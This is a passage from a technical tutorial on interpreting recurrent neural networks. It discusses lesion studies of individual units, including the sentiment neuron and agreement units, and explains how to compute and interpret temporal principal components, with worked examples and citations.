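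The output equals $s$. Unit 1 never varies, so it carries no information about the stimulus. Yet silencing it changes the output to $\max(0, s) - 1$, which is wrong for every stimulus above −1. The lesion sets unit 1 to zero, which puts the network in a state it never visits in normal operation. Replacing unit 1 with a constant 1 would not change the output.

Holding a unit at its mean solves this example, but it can give a unit a value it never takes, such as 0.5 for a unit that is always either 0 or 1. Copying the unit's value from a different trial keeps each value realistic but breaks its relation to the other units. With the two units that hold the cosine and sine of an angle, for example, a copied sine can move the state to (0.9, 0.9), well outside its circle of radius 1. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compare zero, mean and copied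 values in transformers, the non-recurrent networks behind current language models, and argue for replacing a unit's value with the peak of its activity distribution. It seems safest to try at least two replacements and trust the effects that appear with each.

### Units that look untuned

A lesion study can also start from the units that a tuning survey would discard. Insanally, Albanna and colleagues (2024), in *Contributions of cortical neuron firing patterns, synaptic connectivity, and plasticity*, did this in networks of 1,000 spiking units, which send brief pulses instead of continuous values. FORCE learning set the readout weights, while a rule based on the relative timing of spikes adjusted the connections between units. The task was modeled on one the team had taught to rats, which had to respond to one target tone and ignore six others.

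The researchers ranked the 600 units that feed the readout by how much their average firing rate $f$ changed during a trial:

$$m = \sqrt{(f_{\text{stimulus}} - f_{\text{baseline}})^2 + (f_{\text{choice}} - f_{\text{baseline}})^2}$$

Units with a high $m$ are conventionally tuned. Units with an $m$ near zero look untuned, although a decoder could still recover task information from the timing of their spikes. To lesion a group, the team cut its connections to the readout and replaced the spikes it sent to other units with random spikes at the same average rate, which kept the overall drive constant. They measured performance as d′, which compares correct responses to the target with false alarms. A d′ of zero is chance, and the intact networks scored about 4.6.

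| What the team disabled | Share of the 600 units | Loss of d′, least modulated units | Loss of d′, most modulated units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and recurrent signals | 10% | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| Output and recurrent signals | 50% | 2.27 | 2.61 |
| Output signals only | 10% | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| Recurrent signals only | 10% | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Recurrent signals only | 50% | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The 60 units with the least visible tuning mattered more to the output than the 60 with the most. When the team disabled only output signals, the most tuned units mattered more once over 20% of the units were disabled. For recurrent signals, the least tuned units mattered more at every group size, and they also had stronger connections to the rest of the network. Scrambling their spikes made the other units less responsive to the task, so a unit's tuning can depend on units with no apparent tuning.

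It is less certain why the untuned units matter. The team cut the output connections without replacing the lost input to the readout. Silencing half the units, starting with the least tuned, shifted the readout's baseline by 0.47, compared with −0.25 when starting with the most tuned. A unit that fires steadily adds a steady amount to the readout, like unit 1 in the example above, so adding a constant might have repaired part of the damage. For the recurrent connections, Insanally and colleagues conclude that the timing of the untuned units' spikes supports the rest of the network. But these units also fired slightly faster and had stronger connections, so replacing their spikes with random ones probably injected more noise than doing the same to tuned units.

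### Mirror units

Mirror neurons are active both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform it. Because of this tuning, researchers have made large claims about the neurons' role in understanding others, but experimenters can't silence them selectively in an animal because they are too mixed in with other neurons. Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues (2026), in *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model*, silenced their counterparts in a recurrent network instead.

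The researchers trained 20 networks to reproduce the firing rates of neurons recorded while monkeys grasped an object, held still, or watched an experimenter do the same. Each network has 355 units, each matched to one recorded neuron in the parietal area AIP or the frontal motor areas F5 and F6. Because the networks produce no movement, the researchers trained a classifier on each intact network's activity to stand in for the output. They then set chosen units to zero and measured how well the classifier could still distinguish grasping from holding still.

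For every group size, the team silenced 50 random subsets of each kind of unit, then repeated the comparison 100 times with the labels "mirror" and "non-mirror" shuffled. As another control, they zeroed up to 50 units at the classifier's input without rerunning the network. This did not lower accuracy, so the losses in the main experiment came from changes in the activity of the remaining units.

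Among excitatory units, which increase the activity of other units, silencing non-mirror units in F5 and F6 impaired the classification of the monkey's own actions more than silencing mirror units did. For observed actions, the two kinds did not differ significantly in those areas. In AIP, silencing mirror units impaired the classification of observed actions more than silencing non-mirror units did. Guglielmi and colleagues also tested whether the gap between the effects of silencing mirror and non-mirror units differed between observation and execution. The difference was clear in F5, weaker in F6 and not significant in AIP (p = 0.38), so the results do not show that AIP's mirror units specialise in observation.

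In all three areas, silencing inhibitory units, which suppress other units, had much larger effects than silencing excitatory ones, whether or not they were mirror units. Setting inhibitory units to zero stops them from suppressing other units and may drive the network into states unlike any in the recordings, so this result would be stronger if it also held with the units fixed at their mean activity. The classifier's accuracy can also fall without any loss of information, because it was trained on intact activity and the information may have moved to a different pattern. Training a new classifier on the lesioned activity would distinguish such a move from a real loss.

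### Units tied to rotation in a robot controller

A lesion can also target units by their role in a population pattern. In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a network with 512 recurrent units steers a robot arm driven by artificial muscles. During a reach, the network's state rotates, as the state of motor cortex does in monkeys. The researchers scored each unit by multiplying its weight in the main plane of rotation by how closely its activity followed the rotation's phase. They then cut the input and output connections of the top-scoring units and ran the controller without retraining it.

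The reaching error rose more than after random pruning, even though the rotational directions explained less than 15% of the variance in the signal that points toward the target. The directions most predictive of that signal explained 80 to 90%. A component can apparently matter for accurate movement while carrying little of the command to move toward the target. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rotational component helps correct the path sideways.

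Random pruning is a weak control here. Unless the analysis first rescales the units, doubling the size of a unit's activity roughly doubles both factors in its score, so more active units tend to score higher. Units in random groups would then be less active on average, and removing them should do less damage whatever their relation to the rotation. Pruning groups matched for activity would show whether that relation matters.

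### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a well-known tuned unit in an early language model. The model was a recurrent network of 4,096 units, trained without sentiment labels to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. It was a variant of the LSTM (long short-term memory), in which gates control what each unit stores and releases. Across film reviews, the final value of one unit had a distribution with two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A simple threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of reviews in the IMDB dataset correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

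The team also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. The text was mostly positive at +1 and mostly negative at −1. The control was imperfect, since some negative reviews still contained positive sentences, but the experiment showed that the unit affects the output and isn't just correlated with sentiment.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested whether sentiment could be predicted without the sentiment neuron by training classifiers on the network's final state with and without it. Their data included short film reviews from the Stanford and Rotten Tomatoes datasets and product reviews from the customer dataset.

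| Dataset | All units | Sentiment neuron removed | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron made almost no difference. On the Stanford reviews, a classifier given 100 randomly chosen units usually beat one given the sentiment neuron alone. The sentiment information was redundant, as in the two-unit example, although no other single unit had to be as informative as the sentiment neuron.

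These results are compatible with the steering experiment. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the data given to a classifier, which then learned new weights for the remaining units, but they left it active inside the running network. They showed that other units carry the same information, while Radford and colleagues showed that the network responds to this unit when someone sets its value. Neither result shows how much worse the network's own predictions would be without the unit.

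The label "sentiment" also slightly overstates what the unit tracks. Radford and colleagues described it as a running estimate of local sentiment. When Donnelly and Roegiest appended the word "Wonderful" to the Stanford reviews, accuracy with the full final state fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The last few words can evidently outweigh the rest of a short review.

After language models moved from recurrent networks to transformers, researchers began looking for sentiment in directions in activation space rather than in single units. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that one direction captures most of the distinction between positive and negative text across a range of models and tasks. Intervening on that direction changed the models' behaviour.

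Whether single units are a good basis for describing a network can depend on which part of the network one examines. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few learned directions, because they expected single neurons to be hard to interpret. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in certain layers of a transformer give as sparse a description as those learned directions do.

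### Three units for agreement

Subject-verb agreement provides a stronger case for single units. In "The letters from the lawyer are lost", the verb must agree with "letters", even though "lawyer" is closer. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz et al., 2019) traces how an LSTM handles this agreement over long distances. The core of the circuit is two units that store whether the subject is singular or plural, and a third that follows the structure of the sentence and signals when to store and release that information. The evidence is stronger because the researchers also identified how these units interact, rather than relying on tuning or lesions alone.

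In a follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz and colleagues silenced the 1,300 units of an Italian language model one at a time. They flagged a unit if its effect on number agreement was more than three standard deviations below the mean effect of all 1,300. When silencing single units, this comparison is a natural substitute for one with random groups. The threshold is not very strict. If the effects followed a bell curve, about two of the 1,300 units would cross it by chance.

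The results of a further test are harder to attribute to chance. Italian also requires gender agreement, and the researchers tested sentences in which a noun of the other gender could mislead the network. Silencing one well-chosen unit lowered accuracy sharply, and silencing three lowered it to 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also trained 19 more models with the same settings and repeated the single-unit lesions to check that the small number of critical units was not peculiar to one network.

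These experiments are out of date as accounts of language models, but they remain good evidence that a large recurrent network trained only on ordinary text can come to depend on a handful of units for a particular function.

### Sixteen units, partly explained

A very small network should be the easiest place to start explaining a whole network through its units. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, as test cases. One is a recurrent network with 16 units and 432 weights. It reads ten numbers, one at a time, and correctly identifies the position of the second-largest 95.3% of the time.

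ARC's researchers worked out several units from the connections. After they rescaled the units, which leaves the output unchanged, three of them approximately followed these rules, where $x$ is the new number and the right-hand sides use the old activities:

$$r_2 \leftarrow r_2 + r_4, \qquad r_4 \leftarrow \max(0,\; x - r_2 - r_4), \qquad r_7 \leftarrow \max(0,\; r_2 + r_4 - x)$$

Starting from zero, the inputs 0.3, 1.2 and 0.5 give:

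| New number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 | Units 2 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Unit 2 holds the previous maximum, unit 4 the amount by which the new number exceeds it, and unit 7 the amount by which the new number falls short of the current maximum. The current maximum is $r_2 + r_4$, so even this clean example uses two units to hold it. If the sum equals the maximum at one step, it also does at the next, because the first rule copies the old sum into unit 2 and the second puts any increase in unit 4.

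ARC found similar formulas for units 1 and 6, but most of the other 11 units had denser connections and were hard to describe this way. The researchers used the same idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that reached 99% accuracy, but they could not match most of the trained units to units in it.

In the comments on ARC's post, one reader took a different approach and fitted the signals that units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the network. Each was close to

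$$a(\delta)\, M + b(\delta)\, \max(S, 0),$$

where $M$ is the largest number so far, $S$ is the second-largest, and the coefficients depend on $\delta$, the time since the largest number appeared. The fit had an R squared of 0.992, though nearer 0.95 for some subsets of the data. That is an excellent description of the tuning of four units. The reader had only a partial account of how the weights produce it, however, and had not examined ten of the other units. It also remained unclear how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which is the answer it has to give.

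Another reader, Martin Keane, tried lesions, but they did not help much because silencing almost any unit badly reduced accuracy. With 16 units and one task, a lesion shows that a unit is needed but can't separate its function from those of the others. Keane then examined the population and found that its state moves along a spiral in a few dimensions, and that the output weights convert the state's phase into a position. On sequences reduced to their two largest numbers, three directions accounted for 94–98% of the variance in the outputs when the largest came first, and a single direction accounted for 87–93% when the second-largest came first.

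### When to explain a network by its units

A unit-level account is worth attempting if the network has few units, if its units form strong clusters, or if silencing a small group impairs one function but not the others. These conditions justify different amounts of confidence. With few units, a researcher can try to work out each one's role from the weights, but AlgZoo suggests that even 16 units may be too many. Strong clusters justify describing groups of units rather than individual ones, because units within a cluster can still have different tuning.

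A specific lesion effect is the best evidence that particular units matter to the output. Lesioning the group should do more damage than lesioning random groups of equal size and mean activity, and the effect should persist when the units' activity is replaced with a different value. If the damage spreads across every task, or disappears when the units are held at a constant value instead of silenced, there is not enough evidence to include the units' tuning in the explanation. If the group passes none of these tests, it makes more sense to start with the population and return to single units only if the population analysis suggests they matter.

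## Computing the temporal principal components

A population analysis reduces a table of every unit's activity to a few time courses ranked by variance. Before running it, the researcher has to decide what to record, how to arrange the data and what to subtract. Any of these decisions can change which time course ranks first.

### Recording the activity

The readout adds up the activities $\mathbf{r}$, so to explain the output, a researcher should record $\mathbf{r}$ rather than $\mathbf{x}$, the values before the tanh. Suppose $x$ alternates between 2 and 4 in unit A, and between −0.5 and 0.5 in unit B. Unit A then has four times the variance of unit B in $x$. But after the tanh, unit A alternates between 0.964 and 0.999 and unit B between −0.46 and 0.46, so unit B has almost 700 times the variance of unit A in $r$.

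Recording $\mathbf{x}$ makes more sense if the question is how the connections shape the motion. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, study networks whose connections are random apart from one simple added pattern, $m_i n_j / N$. When such a network receives a constant input $I_i$, the average total input to unit $i$ settles at

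$$\mu_i = \kappa\, m_i + I_i,$$

where the single number $\kappa$ measures how strongly the activity lines up with the vector $\mathbf{n}$. On average, then, the inputs lie in the plane that $\mathbf{m}$ and $\mathbf{I}$ define, and in a simulated network of 3,500 units the two largest principal components lay in that plane. Passing a flat trajectory through the tanh generally bends it out of its plane, so PCA of $\mathbf{r}$ may need more components to describe the same motion.

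With real neurons, the variable that PCA analyzes depends on the recording method. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*, recorded matched populations in the motor cortex of mice that felt an object with their whiskers, waited, and then licked left or right. Electrodes recorded spikes, while calcium imaging recorded fluorescence that rises after spikes and fades slowly. In the spike data, changes over time that did not depend on the trial type made up 98.7% of the first component's variance. With slow fluorescent indicators, the largest source was the difference between left and right trials, at 60% in one dataset and 45% in another. The same qualitative change appeared when the researchers passed the recorded spikes through a model of the fluorescence, so the measurement alone can produce much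 of it.

### From the table to the components

Suppose the network has $N$ units and runs for $T$ time steps in each of $K$ conditions. Each row of the table holds all $N$ activities at one time step of one condition, and each column holds the activity of one unit. Twenty conditions of 200 steps with 1,000 units make a table of 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The order of the rows does not affect the loading vectors, because PCA does not use the order in which the states occurred.

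The next step is to subtract from each column its own mean, which moves the centre of the cloud to the origin. Call the result $X$. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard routine in numerical software, then factors it as

$$X = U S V^T.$$

The columns of $U$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so are the columns of $V$. The matrix $S$ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. Each part has a direct meaning:

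- Column $k$ of $V$ is the loading vector $\mathbf{v}_k$, with one weight per unit.
- Column $k$ of $US$ is the temporal component $\mathbf{c}_k$. Multiplying both sides of the equation by $V$ gives $XV = US$, so this column is the projection of every state onto $\mathbf{v}_k$.
- The squared singular value $s_k^2$ is the sum of squares of $\mathbf{c}_k$, and so is proportional to its variance.

The variance curve follows from the squared singular values:

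$$C(D) = \frac{s_1^2 + \dots + s_D^2}{s_1^2 + \dots + s_N^2}.$$

Textbooks often instead compute the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which is $X^TX$ divided by one less than the number of rows. Substituting the decomposition gives $X^TX = V S^2 V^T$, so the eigenvectors are the same loading vectors. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, compare the two methods and note that a covariance matrix for 50,000 variables takes 18.6 gigabytes of memory. For 1,000 units, either method works.

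The sign of a component is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of both $\mathbf{v}_k$ and $\mathbf{c}_k$ leaves $X$ unchanged. If the table has fewer rows than units, the number of nonzero components is at most the number of rows minus one. Some published plots, including Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's, show shares of standard deviation rather than variance, which makes the leading components look less dominant. For example, two components with 80% and 20% of the variance have 67% and 33% of the summed standard deviations.

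### Three units by hand

Take four time steps and two time courses, $a = (1, 0, -1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1, 0, -1)$. Three units carry mixtures of them:

| Time step | Unit 1: $4a+b$ | Unit 2: $4a-2b$ | Unit 3: $2a+2b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

These numbers are too large for a tanh network, but dividing them all by ten would change neither the loading vectors nor the shares of variance. Every column already has a mean of zero. The states at steps 1 and 3 lie on the line through (2, 2, 1), and the states at steps 2 and 4 lie on the line through (1, −2, 2). The two lines are at right angles, because 2 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 0. Both vectors have length 3, so dividing by 3 gives the loading vectors:

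$$\mathbf{v}_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, 1), \qquad \mathbf{v}_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1, -2, 2).$$

Projecting the first state onto $\mathbf{v}_1$ gives (8 + 8 + 2)/3 = 6, and the full time course is $\mathbf{c}_1 = 6a = (6, 0, -6, 0)$. Likewise, $\mathbf{c}_2 = 3b = (0, 3, 0, -3)$. Their sums of squares are 72 and 18, which add up to the table's total of 90, so the two components account for 80% and 20% of the variance, and a third direction orthogonal to both accounts for none.

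Now let the readout weights be $\mathbf{w} = (2, 2, 1)/18$. At step 1 the output is (8 + 8 + 2)/18 = 1, at step 2 it is (2 − 4 + 2)/18 = 0, and steps 3 and 4 give −1 and 0. The output is exactly $a$, although no single unit carries $a$ alone. To see which components contribute, write the output as

$$z(t) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{r}} + \sum_k (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_k)\, c_k(t),$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$ is the vector of means that the researcher subtracted, here zero. The first weight, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_1$, is 1/6, and the second is zero, so all of the output comes from the larger component. With a different readout, the same activity could produce an output that comes entirely from the smaller one.

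In this unusually simple example, the two time courses are uncorrelated and their patterns across the units are at right angles, so PCA recovered $a$ and $b$ separately. Otherwise, it would have returned mixtures of them. This problem is well known in research on event-related potentials, the voltage changes on the scalp that follow a stimulus. Dien (1998), in *Addressing Misallocation of Variance in Principal Components Analysis of Event-Related Potentials*, considers recordings that contain an early wave, a later wave, or both. One component for each wave fits them, but so does one component for the sum of the waves and another for their difference. Variance alone can't show which pair reflects separate processes. Either pair reconstructs an output equally well, as long as the researcher keeps both components.

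### What goes wrong without centring

Adding constants of 4, −2 and −4 to the three units does not change their variation over time, but an SVD of the raw table now ranks a constant component first. The vector of means has a squared length of 16 + 4 + 16 = 36, so over four time steps it adds 144 to the sum of squares, compared with 72 for $\mathbf{c}_1$ and 18 for $\mathbf{c}_2$. The "variance curve" would therefore begin at 62%, even though the first component does not vary over time.

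A common shortcut is to skip the centring and discard the first component, assuming it captures the mean. That works here only because the mean is at right angles to both loading vectors. In general, the first component mixes the mean with the variation around it. When Kim and You left out the centring on a standard dataset of 150 iris flowers, the scatter plot looked much like the correct one, but most of the points had moved.

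The compromise can be hard to interpret. In *New Perspectives on Centering*, Prothero, Hannig and Marron (2021) analyse the mortality of Spanish men at each age from 1908 to 2002. When they subtract the average age curve, the first component shows mortality falling over the century, most strongly among the young. Without this centring, the first component combines that decline with the ordinary pattern of mortality across ages.

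### Rotating the state

As the earlier derivation for linear networks showed, a rotation $Q$ of the state space changes the units' tuning but not the temporal components. The SVD shows that the variance curve stays the same too. Rotating every state in the table gives

$$XQ^T = U S V^T Q^T = U S\, (QV)^T.$$

This is the SVD of the rotated table, with the same $U$ and $S$ as before, so only the loading vectors have rotated.

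In the three-unit example, if we rotate the loading vectors onto the unit axes, the first unit carries $6a$, the second carries $3b$ and the third is silent. PCA returns $6a$ and $3b$, with 80% and 20% of the variance, for both this population and the original. This result depends on $Q$ preserving lengths. Scaling the units by different amounts stretches some axes more than others, which changes the components.

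### Scaling the units

Many PCA programs can divide each unit's activity by its standard deviation, which gives every unit the same variance. In the three-unit example, this changes the shares from 80% and 20% to about 77% and 23%. It also changes the components' time courses. The leading one becomes proportional to $a + 0.22b$, so reconstructing the output $a$ exactly requires both components. In the rotated version, where one unit carries $6a$ and another $3b$, scaling gives the two active units equal variance, so neither component is larger. The results of scaled PCA therefore depend on the choice of unit axes.

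Scaling also magnifies the activity of units that hardly respond. Kayser and Tenke (2003) describe the corresponding problem for event-related potentials, where each variable is a moment in time. Voltages should vary little before the stimulus, because researchers subtract that baseline, and a lot at the peaks of the response. A covariance matrix preserves this difference, but using a correlation matrix, which is equivalent to scaling, gives every moment equal weight. Scaling a network's units likewise gives a nearly silent unit as much weight as a strongly responding one.

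Unit activities in a trained network are usually best left unscaled, since the readout receives them in their original units. The main exception is a network whose activity has no upper limit, such as one with softplus units, because a few very active units can dominate the components. Dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation plus a constant is a compromise that limits the dominant units without inflating the silent ones. Multiplying each readout weight by the same divisor then keeps the output unchanged.

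The term "correlation matrix" can refer to a matrix computed from unscaled data. Sussillo and Abbott use it for the summed products of the raw activities, without scaling them or subtracting their means.

### Averaging over trials

If the network is noisy, a researcher can build the table from single trials or from the trial average for each condition. The components of the averaged table describe activity that repeats from trial to trial, while those of the single-trial table also include noise. A researcher can also compute the loading vectors from the averages, then subtract the same means from single trials and project them onto those vectors.

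Averaging across trials is risky when events occur at different times on different trials. Suppose a network jumps from one state to another at step 10 on half the trials and at step 20 on the rest. Between steps 10 and 20, the average lies halfway between the two states, at a point the network doesn't occupy on any trial. A plot of the averages would show a two-stage transition instead of a single jump.

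### Pooling tasks or separating them

A network that performs several tasks presents another choice. In the earlier switching example, unit 1 carries $s + 1$ in task +1 and is silent in task −1, and unit 2 does the reverse. With stimuli of −1, 0 and 1, there are three reasonable analyses, and each gives a different answer:

| Analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Each task separately | One component per task, with 100% of the variance: unit 1 in task +1 and unit 2 in task −1 |
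| Both tasks together, one mean per unit | The difference $r_1 - r_2$ has 71% of the variance and the sum $r_1 + r_2$ has 29% |
| Both tasks together, one mean per unit and task | Two components with 50% each, and no preferred directions |

The separate analyses describe each task with the fewest components, but their loading vectors do not overlap, so they do not show that one readout serves both tasks. The pooled analysis recovers the direction $r_1 + r_2$ that the output uses, but only as the smaller component. The larger component arises because the active unit changes with the task.

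Pooling can also produce components that reflect differences between average states. In one of Sussillo and Abbott's demonstrations, a network of 1,200 units produces five different periodic outputs, and constant control inputs select which one. These inputs can give the activity a different average for each output. If only one mean is subtracted per unit, up to four components of a pooled analysis could reflect only the differences between those five averages. Subtracting a separate mean for each output removes these differences, which is sensible for studying the oscillations but not for studying how the network keeps its outputs distinct.

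Tasks with more rows also have more influence on the loading vectors. If one task has ten times as many time steps as another, its variance counts about ten times as much. Taking the same number of rows from each task, or weighting the rows, avoids this.

### Removing the response common to all conditions

Much of a network's activity may follow the same course in every condition, for instance a surge when any stimulus arrives. To remove it, the researcher averages each unit over conditions at each time step and subtracts that average:

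$$\tilde r_i(k,t) = r_i(k,t) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k'=1}^{K} r_i(k',t).$$

Removing the response common to all conditions leaves the part of the activity that distinguishes them. In the spike data of Wei and colleagues, this step would remove almost everything in the original first component, and a component that separates left from right trials would probably take its place. This is useful for studying how the animal chooses, but if a network's output rises at the same time in every condition, it would discard part of what the readout uses.

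The subtraction also creates patterns. With two conditions, the remainders are $(\mathbf{r}_1 - \mathbf{r}_2)/2$ and $(\mathbf{r}_2 - \mathbf{r}_1)/2$, which are mirror images. A plot will show the two conditions moving symmetrically in opposite directions even if the network's activity never changed in one of them. With more conditions, the remainders still add up to zero at every time step, so some trajectories must move in directions opposed to others.

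### The other "temporal PCA"

The phrase "temporal PCA" has two meanings. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* uses it roughly as this section does. The study weighted several physiological signals by their loadings and summed them at each second to get one time course per component. In research on event-related potentials, the phrase usually means that the time points are the variables. Each row of the table is a whole waveform from one electrode, participant and condition, and each column is a moment in time. *Parental History of Major Depressive Disorder Moderates the Relation Between Neighborhood Disadvantage* is a recent example, with 34 electrode sites among its observations. Dien calls PCA with channels as variables "spatial PCA", so the method in this section is a spatial PCA in his terms, even though it produces time courses.

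For a single condition, the two tables are transposes of each other. Without centring, the difference would hardly matter, because $X^T = V S U^T$ contains the same factors with $U$ and $V$ exchanged. But standard PCA subtracts the mean of each variable. This removes each unit's average over time if the units are the variables, or the average over units at each moment if the time points are the variables. The terms "row centring" and "column centring" depend on the table's layout, so Prothero and colleagues propose naming the operation after what it centres, either the observations or the variables. Layouts differ between fields. Penn State's course page *Singular Value Decomposition* notes that bioinformatics tables usually have the variables in rows, so users must transpose them before standard PCA software will centre them correctly.

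The three-unit example shows how much the choice can matter. The averages over units at the four time steps are 10/3, 1/3, −10/3 and −1/3. Subtracting them removes 75% of the total sum of squares. The leading time course was $a$ before the subtraction. Afterwards it is mostly $b$ (proportional to $b - 0.45a$) and accounts for 90% of the remaining variance. Applying the readout weights to the altered activities also no longer gives the output, since the result at step 1 is 0.07 instead of 1.

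With several conditions, the two tables are no longer simply transposes of each other. Converting one into the other requires transposing each condition's block separately and restacking the blocks, as Dien explains. When units are the variables, a component is one pattern across units, and its time course can differ between conditions. A component is instead one time course when time points are the variables, and its strength can differ between units and between conditions.

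Each arrangement therefore copes with different data. Suppose a fixed pattern of units becomes active slightly earlier in some conditions than in others. With units as variables, it remains a single component. With time points as variables, the shift in timing adds another, because for a small delay $\delta$

$$f(t - \delta) \approx f(t) - \delta f'(t),$$

and the analysis needs the derivative $f'$ as a second time course. Dien recommends spatial PCA partly for this reason. The opposite case is a group of units that always follows the same time course but varies in which members are most active. That group needs only one component with time points as variables and may need several with units as variables. For explaining an output, the units should be the variables, because the readout has one weight per unit and can only be compared with loading vectors that do too.

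### Eight components of a thousand units

Sussillo and Abbott's study of a 1,000-unit network that produces a sum of four sine waves is the best-known early use of this analysis on a trained recurrent network. They trained the network with the simplest version of FORCE learning, which changes only the readout weights and feeds the output back to every unit. Each unit had random connections to about a tenth of the others, and the network received no external input.

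In a PCA of the trained network's activity, the variance fell steeply from one component to the next, so the state moved mainly within a space of far fewer than 1,000 dimensions. The output rebuilt from the eight largest components alone, using the sum over $(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_k)\,c_k(t)$ above, closely matched the real output.

The number eight may come from the four frequencies that the network receives through its feedback loop. A linear network can respond at each frequency with a sine and a cosine, which makes at most eight independent time courses. The tanh adds further frequencies, but these may be weak. Networks with less regular activity can need more components. Asabuki, Hiratani and Fukai (2018), in *Interactive reservoir computing for chunking information streams*, used FORCE learning to train networks of 300 units to respond to a recurring group of letters in a random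 stream. When they rebuilt the output from the components, the error fell quickly over the first 30 to 40 and slowly after that. Their networks received random letters and noise throughout, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

Sussillo and Abbott caution that the eight components "are not the whole story", because the network must also be stable. The feedback loop explains why a good reconstruction isn't enough. If the feedback weights are $\mathbf{j}$, the loop adds $\mathbf{j}z = \mathbf{j}\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{r}$ to the units' inputs, so the network behaves as if its connections were

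$$W + \mathbf{j}\mathbf{w}^T.$$

The readout weights therefore help generate the activity. In undisturbed motion, the 40th component hardly changes, so its readout weight has almost no effect on the output. But if a disturbance pushes the state along $\mathbf{v}_{40}$ by an amount $\delta$, the output changes by $(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{40})\,\delta$, and the loop sends that change back to all the units. Depending on the weight, the disturbance can die away or grow.

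Sussillo and Abbott's comparison with an earlier method, echo-state learning, supports this. Echo-state learning feeds the exact target back into the network during training, so training never exposes the network to the small errors in its own output. In a typical failure, the output matched the target briefly after training ended and then drifted away. Sussillo and Abbott also fed back mixtures of the target and the network's own output, and most networks were stable only when the target made up less than 15% of the mixture.

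To see what training had determined about the readout weights, they expressed $\mathbf{w}$ in terms of its projections $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_k$ and trained the network from five different starting points. The projections onto the first two components reached the same values every time. The projection onto the 80th ended at a different value in each run, even though all five networks produced the correct output. Learning fixed about the top 50 projections, and the rest depended on the starting value of $\mathbf{w}$. Training is easier because so many solutions work.

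The learning rule helps explain the division. Along a component with variance $\lambda_k$, the learning rate after $M$ updates is

$$\frac{1}{M\lambda_k + \alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that the experimenter chooses. While $M$ is smaller than $\alpha/\lambda_k$, the rate stays near $1/\alpha$, and the corrections along that component mainly keep the output close to the target. Once $M$ is larger, the rate declines and the weight settles. With $\alpha = 1$, a component with a variance of 1 passes this point after one update, and a component with a variance of 0.001 after 1,000. Small components thus go on absorbing errors while the weights on large components settle.

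This makes the figure of 50 harder to interpret than the figure of eight. The dividing line depends on $M$ and $\alpha$, so longer training should fix more of the projections, whether or not stability requires them. The count of 50 fixed projections therefore does not measure how many components keep the network stable. The reconstruction from eight components also does not show that eight would be enough to run the network, because Sussillo and Abbott computed it from activity generated with the full set of readout weights.

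## Separating repeatable activity from noise and from chance structure

PCA ranks components by variance, so a component that is mostly noise can rank far above one that repeats exactly on every trial. Even repeatable activity may have little to do with what the network learned, because smooth activity and short recordings produce orderly components even when no computation underlies them.

### Where trial-to-trial variation comes from

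In an artificial network, trials of the same condition differ only if the input contains noise, the network equation adds a random input to each unit, or the trials start from different random states. Without these sources of randomness, every trial is identical, so the noise variance is zero and repeating a condition adds no information.

Chaotic dynamics are deterministic, but they magnify any existing difference between two runs. If the difference grows by a factor of $e$ every 50 milliseconds, a difference of one part in a million becomes as large as the activity itself in about 0.7 seconds. Rounding errors alone can make runs diverge, since some hardware adds numbers in an order that changes from run to run.

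A spiking network's activity can vary from trial to trial even when its equations have no random term. In *Comparison of FORCE trained spiking and rate neural networks*, Newton and Nicola (2025) trained spiking networks and matched networks whose units output smooth firing rates. In one task, the networks produced a 5 Hz sine wave, and the researchers treated 100 successive cycles as repeated trials. They aligned the cycles by their peaks because the learned frequency was slightly off, and the accumulating delay would otherwise have counted as noise. The spiking units still fired at different times from one cycle to the next.

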